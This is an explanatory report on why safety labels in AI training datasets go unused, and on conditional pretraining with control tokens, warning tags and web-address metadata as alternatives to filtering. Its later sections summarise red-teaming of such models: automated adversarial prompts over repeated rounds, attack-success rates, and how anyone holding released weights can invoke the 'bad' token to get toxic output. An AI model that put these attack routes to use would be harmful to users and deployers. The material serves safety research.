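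Developers can combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering pornography and personal information out of the pretraining data, then training a separate copy of the model for safety and transferring what it learned to the final model. The developers plan to add filters for individual harms, which would let them treat dangerous knowledge and offensive language differently.

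## Which habits and incentives leave labels unused?

Meta and Stability AI said they made their choices because of how filtering would affect the model. CompVis gave no reason for starting Stable Diffusion's training on unfiltered pictures, and a user who never looks at the labels hasn't decided against using them. Six other explanations for unused labels concern how people divide, reward and pay for data work.

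Most of the testimony comes from three interview studies. Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 makers of well-known datasets, including LAION-5B and C4, for *The social construction of datasets* (2024). Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who apply AI in fields such as health care and farming for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). None of these studies set out to interview the people who pretrain large models, and Orr and Crawford found private-sector employees generally reluctant to talk. The interviews are good evidence of attitudes to data work, but we can only infer that those attitudes lead developers to ignore safety scores.

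### Leaving it to the next person

Common Crawl's director told Baack that the organisation doesn't want to remove pages, because a researcher measuring hate speech in some country would need them. The director said that classifying content is "sort of up to the downstream user", and that anyone who wants to change what a language model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

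LAION reasoned similarly when it tagged unsafe pictures and left the filtering to users. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* recounts how one of its members went further after a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B. He replied that the website storing the pictures was responsible because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images".

Model developers can also leave the problem to a later stage. Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's data and relied on safety training to deal with it, and CompVis relied on a checker for finished pictures. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of LAION-5B, Buschek and Thorp call LAION's imperfect tags and disclaimers "a convenient way to avoid responsibility" and add that LAION gave no advice on what responsible use would look like. That is a little harsh, since LAION did ask developers to declare which tagged images they had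 trained on.

Dataset makers say openly that they leave users to decide whether to apply the labels. This half of the explanation is well documented, but it doesn't tell us why users then do nothing. Lucie's developers had the same choice with RedPajama-V2 and applied the labels. A developer who skips them must either not care or expect some later safeguard to be enough. Meta put that expectation in writing, but for CompVis we can only infer it from the checker. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) reminds users that taking no position on a dataset's ethics is still a position, and tells them to look for problems beyond those the makers list.

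### Defaults

LAION-5B included the unsafe pictures by default, whereas C4's text had already been through a word filter. CommonPool's users can't undo its filters for sexual and toxic content, but they can switch off the face blurring in the download tool. Its makers found that models trained on blurred faces performed about as well as models trained on unblurred ones, so users have little reason to switch the blurring off. Counting how many users do so anyway would directly test the power of defaults.

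Developers also stick with a default because they want to compare their models with earlier ones. The BigScience project, which built BLOOM, included filtered Common Crawl text in its corpus partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons", according to a passage that Baack quotes. The same concern could discourage a team from filtering more strictly than everyone else, because the team could no longer tell whether a change in scores came from the model's design or from the data.

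Using a ready-made selection can become a habit, as happened with LAION's aesthetics score. LAION published the high-scoring pictures as separate datasets, ranging from about 1.2 billion pictures scoring at least 4.5 to about 625,000 scoring at least 6.5. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that computer vision researchers now commonly use 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. The unsafe score never gained a similar standard threshold.

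Inertia does not explain Stable Diffusion 1 well, however, because CompVis did filter by the watermark score. The argument that defaults leave labels unused is based on what users did, and none of the interviewees quoted here says they kept harmful data because it was the default.

### What earns credit

Developers may mainly use the labels that improve results people notice, which would help explain CompVis's choice of columns. A better aesthetics score means prettier pictures, and developers adopted the score even though it was developed haphazardly. Taylor and colleagues used public documents and a video to reconstruct how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, worked alone to build the predictor that produces the score. He chose its design by looking at the results, and gave its three sets of training pictures equal weight because that suited his "subjective taste".

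Eighteen volunteers rated one of those sets, which was documented in a single sentence. Taylor and colleagues found it only through an unlisted video, in which Schuhmann says he can no longer find some of his code. Developers still used the score to select training data for Stable Diffusion and to judge other models' pictures. People will evidently use a label despite doubts about its quality if they like the result.

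In 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who described similar incentives. They said that improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded, while work on models led to publications, citations and jobs. Clients expected "magic" and gave little thought to the data, so some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. Many practitioners had also learned on small, clean datasets and had no training in collecting or documenting data.

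Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes growing trouble later. For example, a system for detecting traffic violations can fail because the weather has moved a camera slightly. Of the 53 practitioners they interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 percent two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The effects of an unused safety label can also be delayed. Thiel's report on abuse images in LAION-5B came 16 months after the release of Stable Diffusion.

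But the 92 percent figure covers problems like faulty sensors and a lack of medical expertise, not neglected safety labels. Also, 74 percent of these practitioners had to collect data from scratch, whereas a developer who pretrains on the web starts with billions of pages. The study does support a general claim about the status of data work, and there is similar evidence from computer vision. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) analysed how researchers in that field describe their datasets and found that they valued efficiency at the expense of care, and model work at the expense of data work.

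Jitsev, who worked on LAION-5B, told Orr and Crawford that increasing the scale forces a system to develop new capabilities. Nagel of Common Crawl said people criticised even the largest public collections as "not big enough, or not complete enough". Some of the dataset makers they interviewed thought that a larger dataset would also dilute its harmful content. *No Safe Dose* found that the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number, so dilution works only if the added data is cleaner than the old.

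Developers now get recognition for work on pretraining data. RefinedWeb and Dolma are well known because of how their makers selected text, DataComp turned data selection into a contest, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS has a track for dataset papers. But developers get credit for data work that raises benchmark scores, and most benchmarks don't measure what a safety filter improves. Weber and colleagues, for instance, compared many filters for RedPajama-V2 without testing how toxic the resulting models were.

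Secrecy weakens the incentive further, because outsiders can't praise or blame a company for a filter they don't know about. Stability AI published the filter threshold for Stable Diffusion 2, but Taylor and colleagues note that its model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. They suggest that criticism of LAION and of AI companies may have made developers more cautious. Salvaggio argues in an opinion article, *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (2024), that companies benefit from this secrecy, and points out that independent researchers, rather than the developers, reported the abuse images.

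### Labels lost in copying

When a dataset maker deletes an item, every later copy lacks it too. A label remains useful only if everyone who copies the data keeps the label and it still describes the data. If somebody writes new captions for a set of pictures, a toxicity score for the old captions no longer applies, though a score computed from the pictures still would.

Retracted research papers offer a way to measure this kind of loss, because journals and catalogues mark them publicly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and estimated that it contains about 12,229 of them. A check of 145 of these found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus for 115 (79 percent). Yet the information was easy to get, since the public catalogue OpenAlex correctly flagged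 392 of 397 retracted papers in a separate sample.

A careful developer could check the corpus against a catalogue of retractions, although a retraction is not a safety label. Someone who works from the corpus alone would usually have no sign that a text in it had been retracted.

Deletions are more durable than labels. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a dataset with new captions that draws on Re-LAION-5B, which LAION had already cleaned of links to known abuse material. Developers who had taken their pictures from the older version did not benefit from that cleaning. The makers of PLIP, a model for medical images, used 32,000 pictures from LAION-5B and did not rigorously filter them for abuse material, according to *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024). That paper raises the possibility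 that such material got into the training data, but doesn't report finding any.

Copying is a plausible reason labels go unused in derived datasets, though the evidence is indirect. It can't explain the best-known case, because CompVis used LAION's own metadata, which included the unsafe scores.

### Time, money and computing

Volunteers assembled LAION's dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, a newsletter article. Buschek and Thorp calculate that looking at each of its images for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. The people who made C4, also under pressure, told Orr and Crawford in interviews that they looked for "the fastest way to satisfy these constraints" and that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit".

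Another of their interviewees had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture and ended up with too many men. He wanted a balance, but he was short of time and money and didn't want to throw away recordings the team already had. A developer who has paid to download and process billions of items may be just as unwilling to discard some of them.

Documentation also takes time. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed standard questions for dataset makers to answer, acknowledges that answering them creates extra work and that no maker can foresee every use of a dataset.

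These costs help explain why labels are crude and why few people check them. They are a weak reason to ignore a finished label, since applying a threshold takes so little work. *Finding out* what a threshold does to a model is more expensive, because a developer has to train at least one model with the filter and one without. The Dolma team's test models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so compared with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, one such test takes

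(1.2 × 150) / (7 × 2,000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percent of the computing. A large company can afford several tests like that, but a group of volunteers may not be able to. Cost is therefore not a convincing explanation for Llama 2: Meta had plenty of computing power and had already paid to score its English text for toxicity.

### Warnings that users can ignore

LAION advised against using its data in products, and the makers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion used it anyway. Research on face datasets suggests that even withdrawing a dataset has limited effect. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cite one of three datasets or something derived from it. The three are MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces; DukeMTMC, surveillance-style video from Duke University's campus; and Labeled Faces in the Wild,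 a face recognition test from 2007.

The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew the datasets in April 2019 after critics objected to how the data was collected and used. In a 20 percent sample of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues still found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. If the other papers are similar, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365.

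Most of these uses went through derived datasets. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* describes an earlier count by the same team, which found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after its removal. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that 116 of them relied on derived versions.

Licence restrictions also had little effect. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but of 21 online repositories that offered models trained on it, 18 used commercial licences and only three repeated the restriction. Peng and colleagues also read online discussions of whether such restrictions carry over from data to models. One participant wrote that more or less everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The team calls this evidence anecdotal. It also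 found no clear sign of commercial use of another dataset, DukeMTMC.

Some of these researchers may not have seen a clear warning. After the withdrawals, DukeMTMC's web page returned an error and MS-Celeb-1M's page contained only filler text. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not on any official page. Users also had no reliable way to look up a dataset's status, since none of the 38 datasets whose management the team examined had a stable identifier.

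*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is still no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and that makers often don't explain a withdrawal or tell people to stop using the dataset. It reproduces one good example, a page for the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset with a prominent notice not to use it. In 2019, the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a disclaimer against relying on the dataset to judge commercial systems. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* counted more than 3,000 downloads of the dataset in one month of 2024, though the disclaimer doesn't forbid research.

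CommonPool's makers say they intend it for academic research and don't condone training deployed models on it, but they released the dataset's table under a licence that permits commercial use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found people on the project's discussion page who said they were downloading CommonPool for a company, possibly for research.

All of this concerns whole datasets, so it applies only partly to safety labels. A researcher who stops using a withdrawn dataset loses all of it, whereas a developer who removes items labeled as adult content usually loses a few percent of the data at most. Developers therefore gain much less by ignoring the label, so disregard for warnings can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues want dataset makers, users and conferences to share responsibility, for example by having reviewers require authors to justify their choice of datasets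 and confirm that they followed the terms of use.

The table matches the documented cases to the explanations they support.

| Documented case | Explanation it supports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl leaves classification to users | responsibility passed on | testimony, in Baack's interviews |
| Meta keeps toxic text in Llama 2's data and relies on safety training | responsibility passed on | Meta's written reasons |
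| BigScience keeps Common Crawl text so that models stay comparable | defaults | written reason, about the source rather than a label |
| Users who do nothing get LAION-5B with its unsafe pictures | defaults | inferred |
| Practitioners say data work earns little recognition | rewards | testimony from applied AI, in Sambasivan and colleagues |
| CompVis filters by aesthetics and watermark scores but reports no filter on the unsafe score | rewards | inferred |
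| Retraction notices are missing from a corpus of scientific papers | labels lost in copying | measured, but for a different kind of label |
| C4's makers describe shortcuts and a dataset too large to audit | cost | testimony, in Orr and Crawford's interviews |
| Researchers keep using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their withdrawal | warnings without force | use measured by Peng and colleagues; motives inferred |
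| Developers use LAION-5B in products against its makers' advice | warnings without force | use disclosed; motives inferred |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier find no mention of filtering for ten of 37 systems | none in particular | silence, which fits all six explanations and also unreported filtering |

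## How can a model be trained on the labels instead of losing the labelled data?

Conditional pretraining keeps the labelled text in the training data and shows the model the labels. It is meant to avoid the drawbacks of both filtering and ignoring the labels. A model can't learn from text that a developer has filtered out, but if the developer ignores the labels, the model learns to write harmful text as readily as any other.

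### Control codes

The method grew out of research on controlling a model's style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a code before each stretch of text to identify its type of source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. After training, a user chooses the code. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code "Horror" and a positive customer review under "Reviews". An ordinary language model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*, while CTRL learns *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of the text given its code *c*.

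Keskar and colleagues already knew where each text came from, so they didn't need a classifier. To apply the same idea to safety, a developer has to label each text by its harmfulness instead of its source, using a classifier or existing safety labels.

In an early trial, toxicity labels reduced toxic output much less than filtering did. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents and put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of a random sample of them. They then put the "non-toxic" token in front of every test prompt. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 48 to 44 percent. Further training on non-toxic documents alone, which amounts to filtering, lowered it to 23 percent. But OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2 without these labels, so the trial tested only the effect of adding them after pretraining.

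### The method step by step

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the labels from the start of pretraining. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split each document into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and score each segment.
2. Put a "good" control token in front of every segment whose score passes a threshold, and a "bad" one in front of the rest.
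3. Train the model on the marked text with the ordinary prediction loss.
4. At use, begin with the "good" token and block the "bad" one.

For toxicity, the scorer was Detoxify, a public classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The table shows three invented sentences, with invented scores, marked at two thresholds. Korbak and colleagues used the stricter threshold.

| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Token at a threshold of 0.5 | Token at 0.00056 |
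|---|---|---|---|
| The council is closing the pool on Friday. | 0.0004 | good | good |
| Whoever voted for this is a brainless idiot. | 0.98 | bad | bad |
| My kids are going to hate it. | 0.004 | good | bad |

Only about the safest 5 percent of sentences received the "good" token, one of the researchers explained in a reply to readers of the team's online summary, *pretraining language models with human preferences*, so "bad" mostly meant "not among the very safest". A filter this strict would delete the other 95 percent, but conditioning on the tokens keeps every sentence as training material.

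To compare the losses, let a document consist of segments *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be everything before segment *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* the segment's control token.

| Training | Loss for one document |
|---|---|
| Plain | −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* ∣ *h<sub>i</sub>*) |
| Filtering | the same sum if the document's average score passes the threshold, otherwise 0 |
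| Conditioning | −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [log *p*(*c<sub>i</sub>* ∣ *h<sub>i</sub>*) + log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* ∣ *h<sub>i</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>*)] |

With conditioning, the model learns to predict each segment from its token, and also to predict the token from the text before it. One insult often follows another, so after an insult in the prompt, the model would probably produce the "bad" token and continue in the same tone. The fourth step prevents this by blocking that token. For prose, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both tokens to zero once the text had begun, so the opening "good" applied to all of it. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a commentary on the paper, suggests reading the probability of the "bad" token before setting it to zero. A sudden rise could warn the operator that a user is pushing the model towards harmful text.

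The method needs no new training software. In Korbak's published code for the experiments, plain training, filtering and conditioning all use the same loss function, and only the preparation of the data differs. The team also left a random 1 percent of sentences unmarked. This made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which has no control tokens, and hardly affected safety.

Using the labels already in public datasets is harder. Korbak and colleagues found that conditioning worked substantially better with a token for every segment than with one for the whole document. The adult-content labels in OSCAR and the word counts in RedPajama-V2 apply to whole documents, so a developer using this method would have to score the text again, sentence by sentence. The team expects scoring to take little computing compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than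 the model being trained. A developer can also reuse the scores in later training runs.

Other researchers have shown the label to the model in different ways. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning tag at random points inside unsafe text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes letting a model read toxic text without training it to predict that text.

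### An example with 100 segments

Suppose 3 of 100 segments are toxic, and the labeller flags 2 of them and nothing else. Filtering leaves 98 segments, one of them toxic. Conditioning keeps all 100 and marks 98 as "good", including the toxic one the labeller missed.

| | Plain training | Filtering | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments the model trains on | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Toxic segments among them | 3 | 1 | 3 |
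| Segments the model imitates at use | 100 | 98 | the 98 marked "good" |
| Toxic share of those | 3% | 1.02% | 1.02% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak describes the target of conditional training as

*p*(*x* | good) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(good | *x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the distribution of web text and *p*(good | *x*) comes from the scorer. In the example, 3 percent of segments are toxic, the labeller passes a third of those, and it passes 98 percent of all segments. The toxic share of "good" segments is therefore (0.03 × 1/3) / 0.98 ≈ 0.0102.

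If both models reproduced their data perfectly, they would write toxic text equally often, because both learned from the toxic text that the labeller missed. But the conditioned model has also learned from the 2 segments that the labeller caught. In principle, this could preserve its ability to recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakens this ability, but Korbak and colleagues didn't test whether conditioning preserves it.

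False alarms can make filtering discard far more than two segments in a hundred. If the labeller also flags 10 harmless segments, filtering leaves only 88, while conditioning still trains the model on all 100. The model learns what the 10 harmless segments contain, but under the "bad" token.

Conditioning weakens the objection that filters delete too much harmless text, but it doesn't remove the labelling bias that causes many false alarms. If a labeller marks most sentences in African American English as "bad", the model will still learn the dialect but will seldom write it when the developer asks for "good" text. Korbak and colleagues cite filter bias as one reason to keep the data, but they don't measure whether conditioning treats such dialects any better.

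### The founding experiment

Korbak and colleagues used the design of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens. They chose three kinds of undesirable text that software can detect cheaply:

- *Toxicity.* The team took 1.95 million documents from The Pile and scored each sentence with Detoxify.
- *Personal information.* For the same amount of text from The Pile, a program called Scrubadub looked for names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar details. A sentence was "good" only if the program found none.
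- *Code style.* The team took 1.5 million files of Python code and used a standard checker to find lines that break PEP8, the language's official style guide. Again, a line had to be free of detected faults to count as "good".

They compared plain training with five methods that use the scores. Besides conditioning and filtering, they tried *unlikelihood* training, which teaches the model to give low probability to the words in badly scored segments. *Reward-weighted regression* makes well-scored segments count for more in the loss. *Advantage-weighted regression* also weights segments, but by how their scores compare with the scores the model predicted.

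To measure how well a model avoided undesirable text, the team had it write 4,096 samples without a prompt and ran the same scorer over them. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 after plain training and 0.0011 after conditioning, nearly thirteen times lower. With both conditioning and filtering, the scores were still falling when training ended. Filtering ranked first or second on every task by this measure, and it beat conditioning on code style.

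Using the same scorer for training and testing makes every method that learns from it look better than it is. In the example with 100 segments, the labeller would find no toxic text among the 98 "good" segments and report a rate of zero, although the true rate is about 1 percent. The figure of 0.0011 shows that the model learned to write text that Detoxify gives low toxicity scores, but it doesn't show how human readers would judge that text.

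### Conditioning against filtering on ability

The team measured ability mainly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI. On toxicity and code style, conditioning gave the best overall trade-off between ability and safety. On personal information, some other methods did better than conditioning on one of these but worse on the other. Filtering reduced ability more than any other method did on personal information and code style.

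The researchers also trained the finished prose models further on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average scores in separate columns for the toxicity and personal-information experiments.

| Method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
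| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditioning stayed close to plain training in both columns, but its lead over filtering is small. For the toxicity models, the lead is 0.4 points, which could be chance because the averages varied by about half a point when the team repeated the further training. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, conditioning slightly beat plain training, while the other methods lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity experiment.

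Code was an exception, as conditioning did worse than plain training on HumanEval, a test of whether a model can write working programs. Filtering did at least as well as conditioning, and it matched plain training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. A developer who cared only about tidy, working Python would have had good reason to filter.

The filter in this experiment was also much harsher than most real safety filters. According to the replies under the online summary, the team kept the best-scoring 25 percent of documents and repeated them about four times to reach the full training length. The filter also deleted whole documents, while conditioning worked on single sentences. The results therefore show that conditioning reduces a model's ability less than discarding three quarters of a corpus does, but not that it beats a mild filter that deletes sentences, like the one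 the Dolma team used.

### Starting early or correcting later

Meta had planned to deal with the toxic text in Llama 2's data after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues compared leaving this work until later with conditioning from the start. They took models trained in the ordinary way on either 50 or 90 percent of the data, then used the scores to train them on the rest with each of the five methods. The total amount of training was the same in every case.

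Conditioning from the start of training gave the best safety scores on all three tasks. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 when conditioning was used only for the second half of training and 0.0023 when it was used only for the last tenth. The researchers suggest that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it unlearns bad behaviour, though they say they have no strong evidence for this.

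The comparison was somewhat unfair to late conditioning. When the team added the two control tokens to a model that had never seen them, its safety and ability both dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. But late correction also had more data than it would normally get, since even a tenth of the training budget is far more than developers usually used for this kind of fine-tuning.

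The later training also differed from the kind that developers use for chatbots. The team tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, but left it out because the results were uncompetitive. The researchers say that conditional pretraining is unlikely to need as few examples as reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant. They recommend conditional pretraining as a better starting point that could reduce later training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Meta could have replaced Llama 2's safety training with control tokens.

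### Prompts written to cause trouble

Samples generated without a prompt are little guide to how a model responds to a user determined to get bad output. To imitate such a user, the team had another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to draw out toxic text, personal information or badly styled code. After each round, they showed InstructGPT some of the prompts that had worked best and asked for more. They repeated this ten-round procedure ten times for each model.

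On toxicity and personal information, conditioned models still scored up to ten times better than plainly trained ones after all ten rounds. Conditioning helped more when it started early. On personal information, the model conditioned from the start scored as badly after ten rounds with InstructGPT as a fine-tuned model did after one. Unlikelihood training resisted toxic prompts best by a wide margin but was the weakest method on personal information.

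None of the methods made a model safe. The scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off. The most effective single prompts also tell a less favourable story than the averages:

| Task | Worst prompt, plain training | Worst prompt, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Conditioning greatly reduced the damage from the worst toxic prompt, but on the other two tasks the conditioned model's worst prompt scored higher than the plainly trained model's. The worst prompt for personal information was a list of made-up e-mail addresses, which a model can continue without having memorised anybody's details. For code, the score covered the prompt as well as the answer, so a badly styled prompt raised it whatever the model wrote. These are single examples and much weaker evidence than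 the averages, but they show that the "good" token doesn't reliably override a strong pattern in the prompt.

### What stays in the model

A conditioned model can still write the text its developer wanted to avoid. When a reader asked what the models wrote after the "bad" token, one of the researchers replied that they tended to write toxic text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the "good" token to every request and block users from entering the "bad" one. If it releases the weights, anyone can use the "bad" token. Readers of the summary suggested deleting that token before release, so that users would have to rediscover it, but nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

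The safe behaviour also depends on the person who runs the model starting it with the right token. With Korbak and colleagues' strict threshold, about 95 percent of sentences carried the "bad" token. A model that starts without a token would therefore probably generate "bad" most of the time and write much like a model trained without the tokens. Someone who copies the weights but doesn't know about the tokens could lose most of the benefit.

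This makes conditioning a poor choice for dangerous technical knowledge. Unlike the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, a conditioned model would have learned the sensitive biology, and the control token would only make it less likely to output that knowledge. The drawback matters less for toxic language, because filtered models can produce that too.

A single pair of tokens also can't mark text as acceptable in one product but not in another. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* proposes separate tags for different kinds of content, so that a company could block sexual content in a customer service bot but allow it in a tool for novelists. With filtering, the developer has to make the same choice for all users. The same commentary points out that each tag needs its own accurate classifier, and that the method would probably not withstand skilled attackers.

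Korbak and colleagues' models were also far too small to be useful assistants, and they said they weren't sure whether the results would change in models with billions of parameters. Other teams have since tried conditioning at that size. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used labels for quality instead of harm.

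## How has conditioning on labels done in larger and more recent models?

Google used toxicity control tokens in a commercial model, PaLM 2, soon after Korbak and colleagues published their experiment. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it had added the tokens to a small part of the pretraining data, and that this made toxicity controllable at inference without harming the model's other abilities. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues attached either a raw toxicity score or a written instruction about toxicity to the training text. They report that this made models significantly less toxic and no less useful.

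PaLM 2 is still the clearest case of a large developer saying it used the method. The later accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic discussed above, and the data-filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, mention filtering but not control tokens. Some developers may use control tokens without saying so. Most of the public evidence comes from research models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are much larger than Korbak's but far smaller than leading models.

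### A warning tag inside harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* combined tagging with several other changes to the training data of SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The paper first used GPT-4o-mini to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained a small classifier on 10,000 examples. It also had a larger language model score the pages and used the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but raises more false alarms.

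Another language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then lessons about why such requests are wrong. The team also inserted copies of a special warning token at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5 percent of its length, and put none in safe text.

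SafeLM learns to predict the warning token wherever harmful text is likely. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions to choose among possible continuations. At each step, it checks how probable the warning token would be after each continuation, discards the half where that token is most probable, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show one step in which SafeBeam keeps a single continuation.

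| Continuation | Probability of the text | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | discarded |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | chosen |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | discarded |
| D | 0.15 | 0.01 | passes, but less likely than B |

Ordinary decoding would favour A. SafeBeam always discards half the continuations, even if all of them are harmless, and if all of them are harmful it can only choose among the less harmful ones.

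*Safety Pretraining* reports in its published abstract that attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The team measured this after safety training and a further round of training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safeguards. The team's step-by-step comparison shows that the fall resulted from the combined methods.

| Training data | Attack success |
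|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | 8.3% |

Tags and SafeBeam account for about half of the difference between the first and last rows (14.7 of 30.5 points). (The preprint's text gives 20.0 percent for the moral lessons where its chart has 23.0, which would make the contribution of tags and SafeBeam smaller.) The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of SafeBeam, and it doesn't test tags without the rewritten pages and refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* describes SafeLM's tags as much less effective without SafeBeam. It suggests that a tag at a random position may come before the harmful passage it is supposed to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just read.

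Some members of the same team later tested when to introduce these changes. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of training and the modified data after that. No single starting point was best for everything. With SafeBeam, models were generally safest when they saw the tags from the beginning, but a later start helped them resist attack phrases that software had optimised against the model. With ordinary decoding, starting at 20 or 60 percent usually worked better.

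### The web address as a label

A label can come from existing metadata instead of a classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. Most web datasets already contain this information. Their method, MeCo, trains the model to predict the page's text but not the domain.

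Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests with MeCo and 55.7 percent without it. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7 percent, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. MeCo also helped at other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

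The team left the addresses out for the last 10 percent of training. A model trained with addresses to the end depended on them, and without an address it scored 28.8 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7 percent for an ordinary model. Leaving them out at the end solves a problem with Korbak's control tokens, because a MeCo model works normally for users who don't know about the labels.

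Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored their toxicity with Detoxify. An ordinary model given no address produced toxic text several times as often as the MeCo model did when its prompt began with en.wikipedia.org. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, but the reduction was smaller. This benefit depends on someone supplying the address, and a user could just as easily type a disreputable one. The MeCo model answered 53.6 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when given the address of 4chan, compared with 60.9 percent when given the address of a trivia site.

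In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and could not reproduce MeCo's gain, which they suggest may be because they used different data and tests. Models trained throughout on a mix of pages with and without their web addresses did as well as ordinarily trained models while using 40 percent fewer tokens, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. Labels for educational quality or topic didn't speed up training, although topic labels helped steer what the model wrote.

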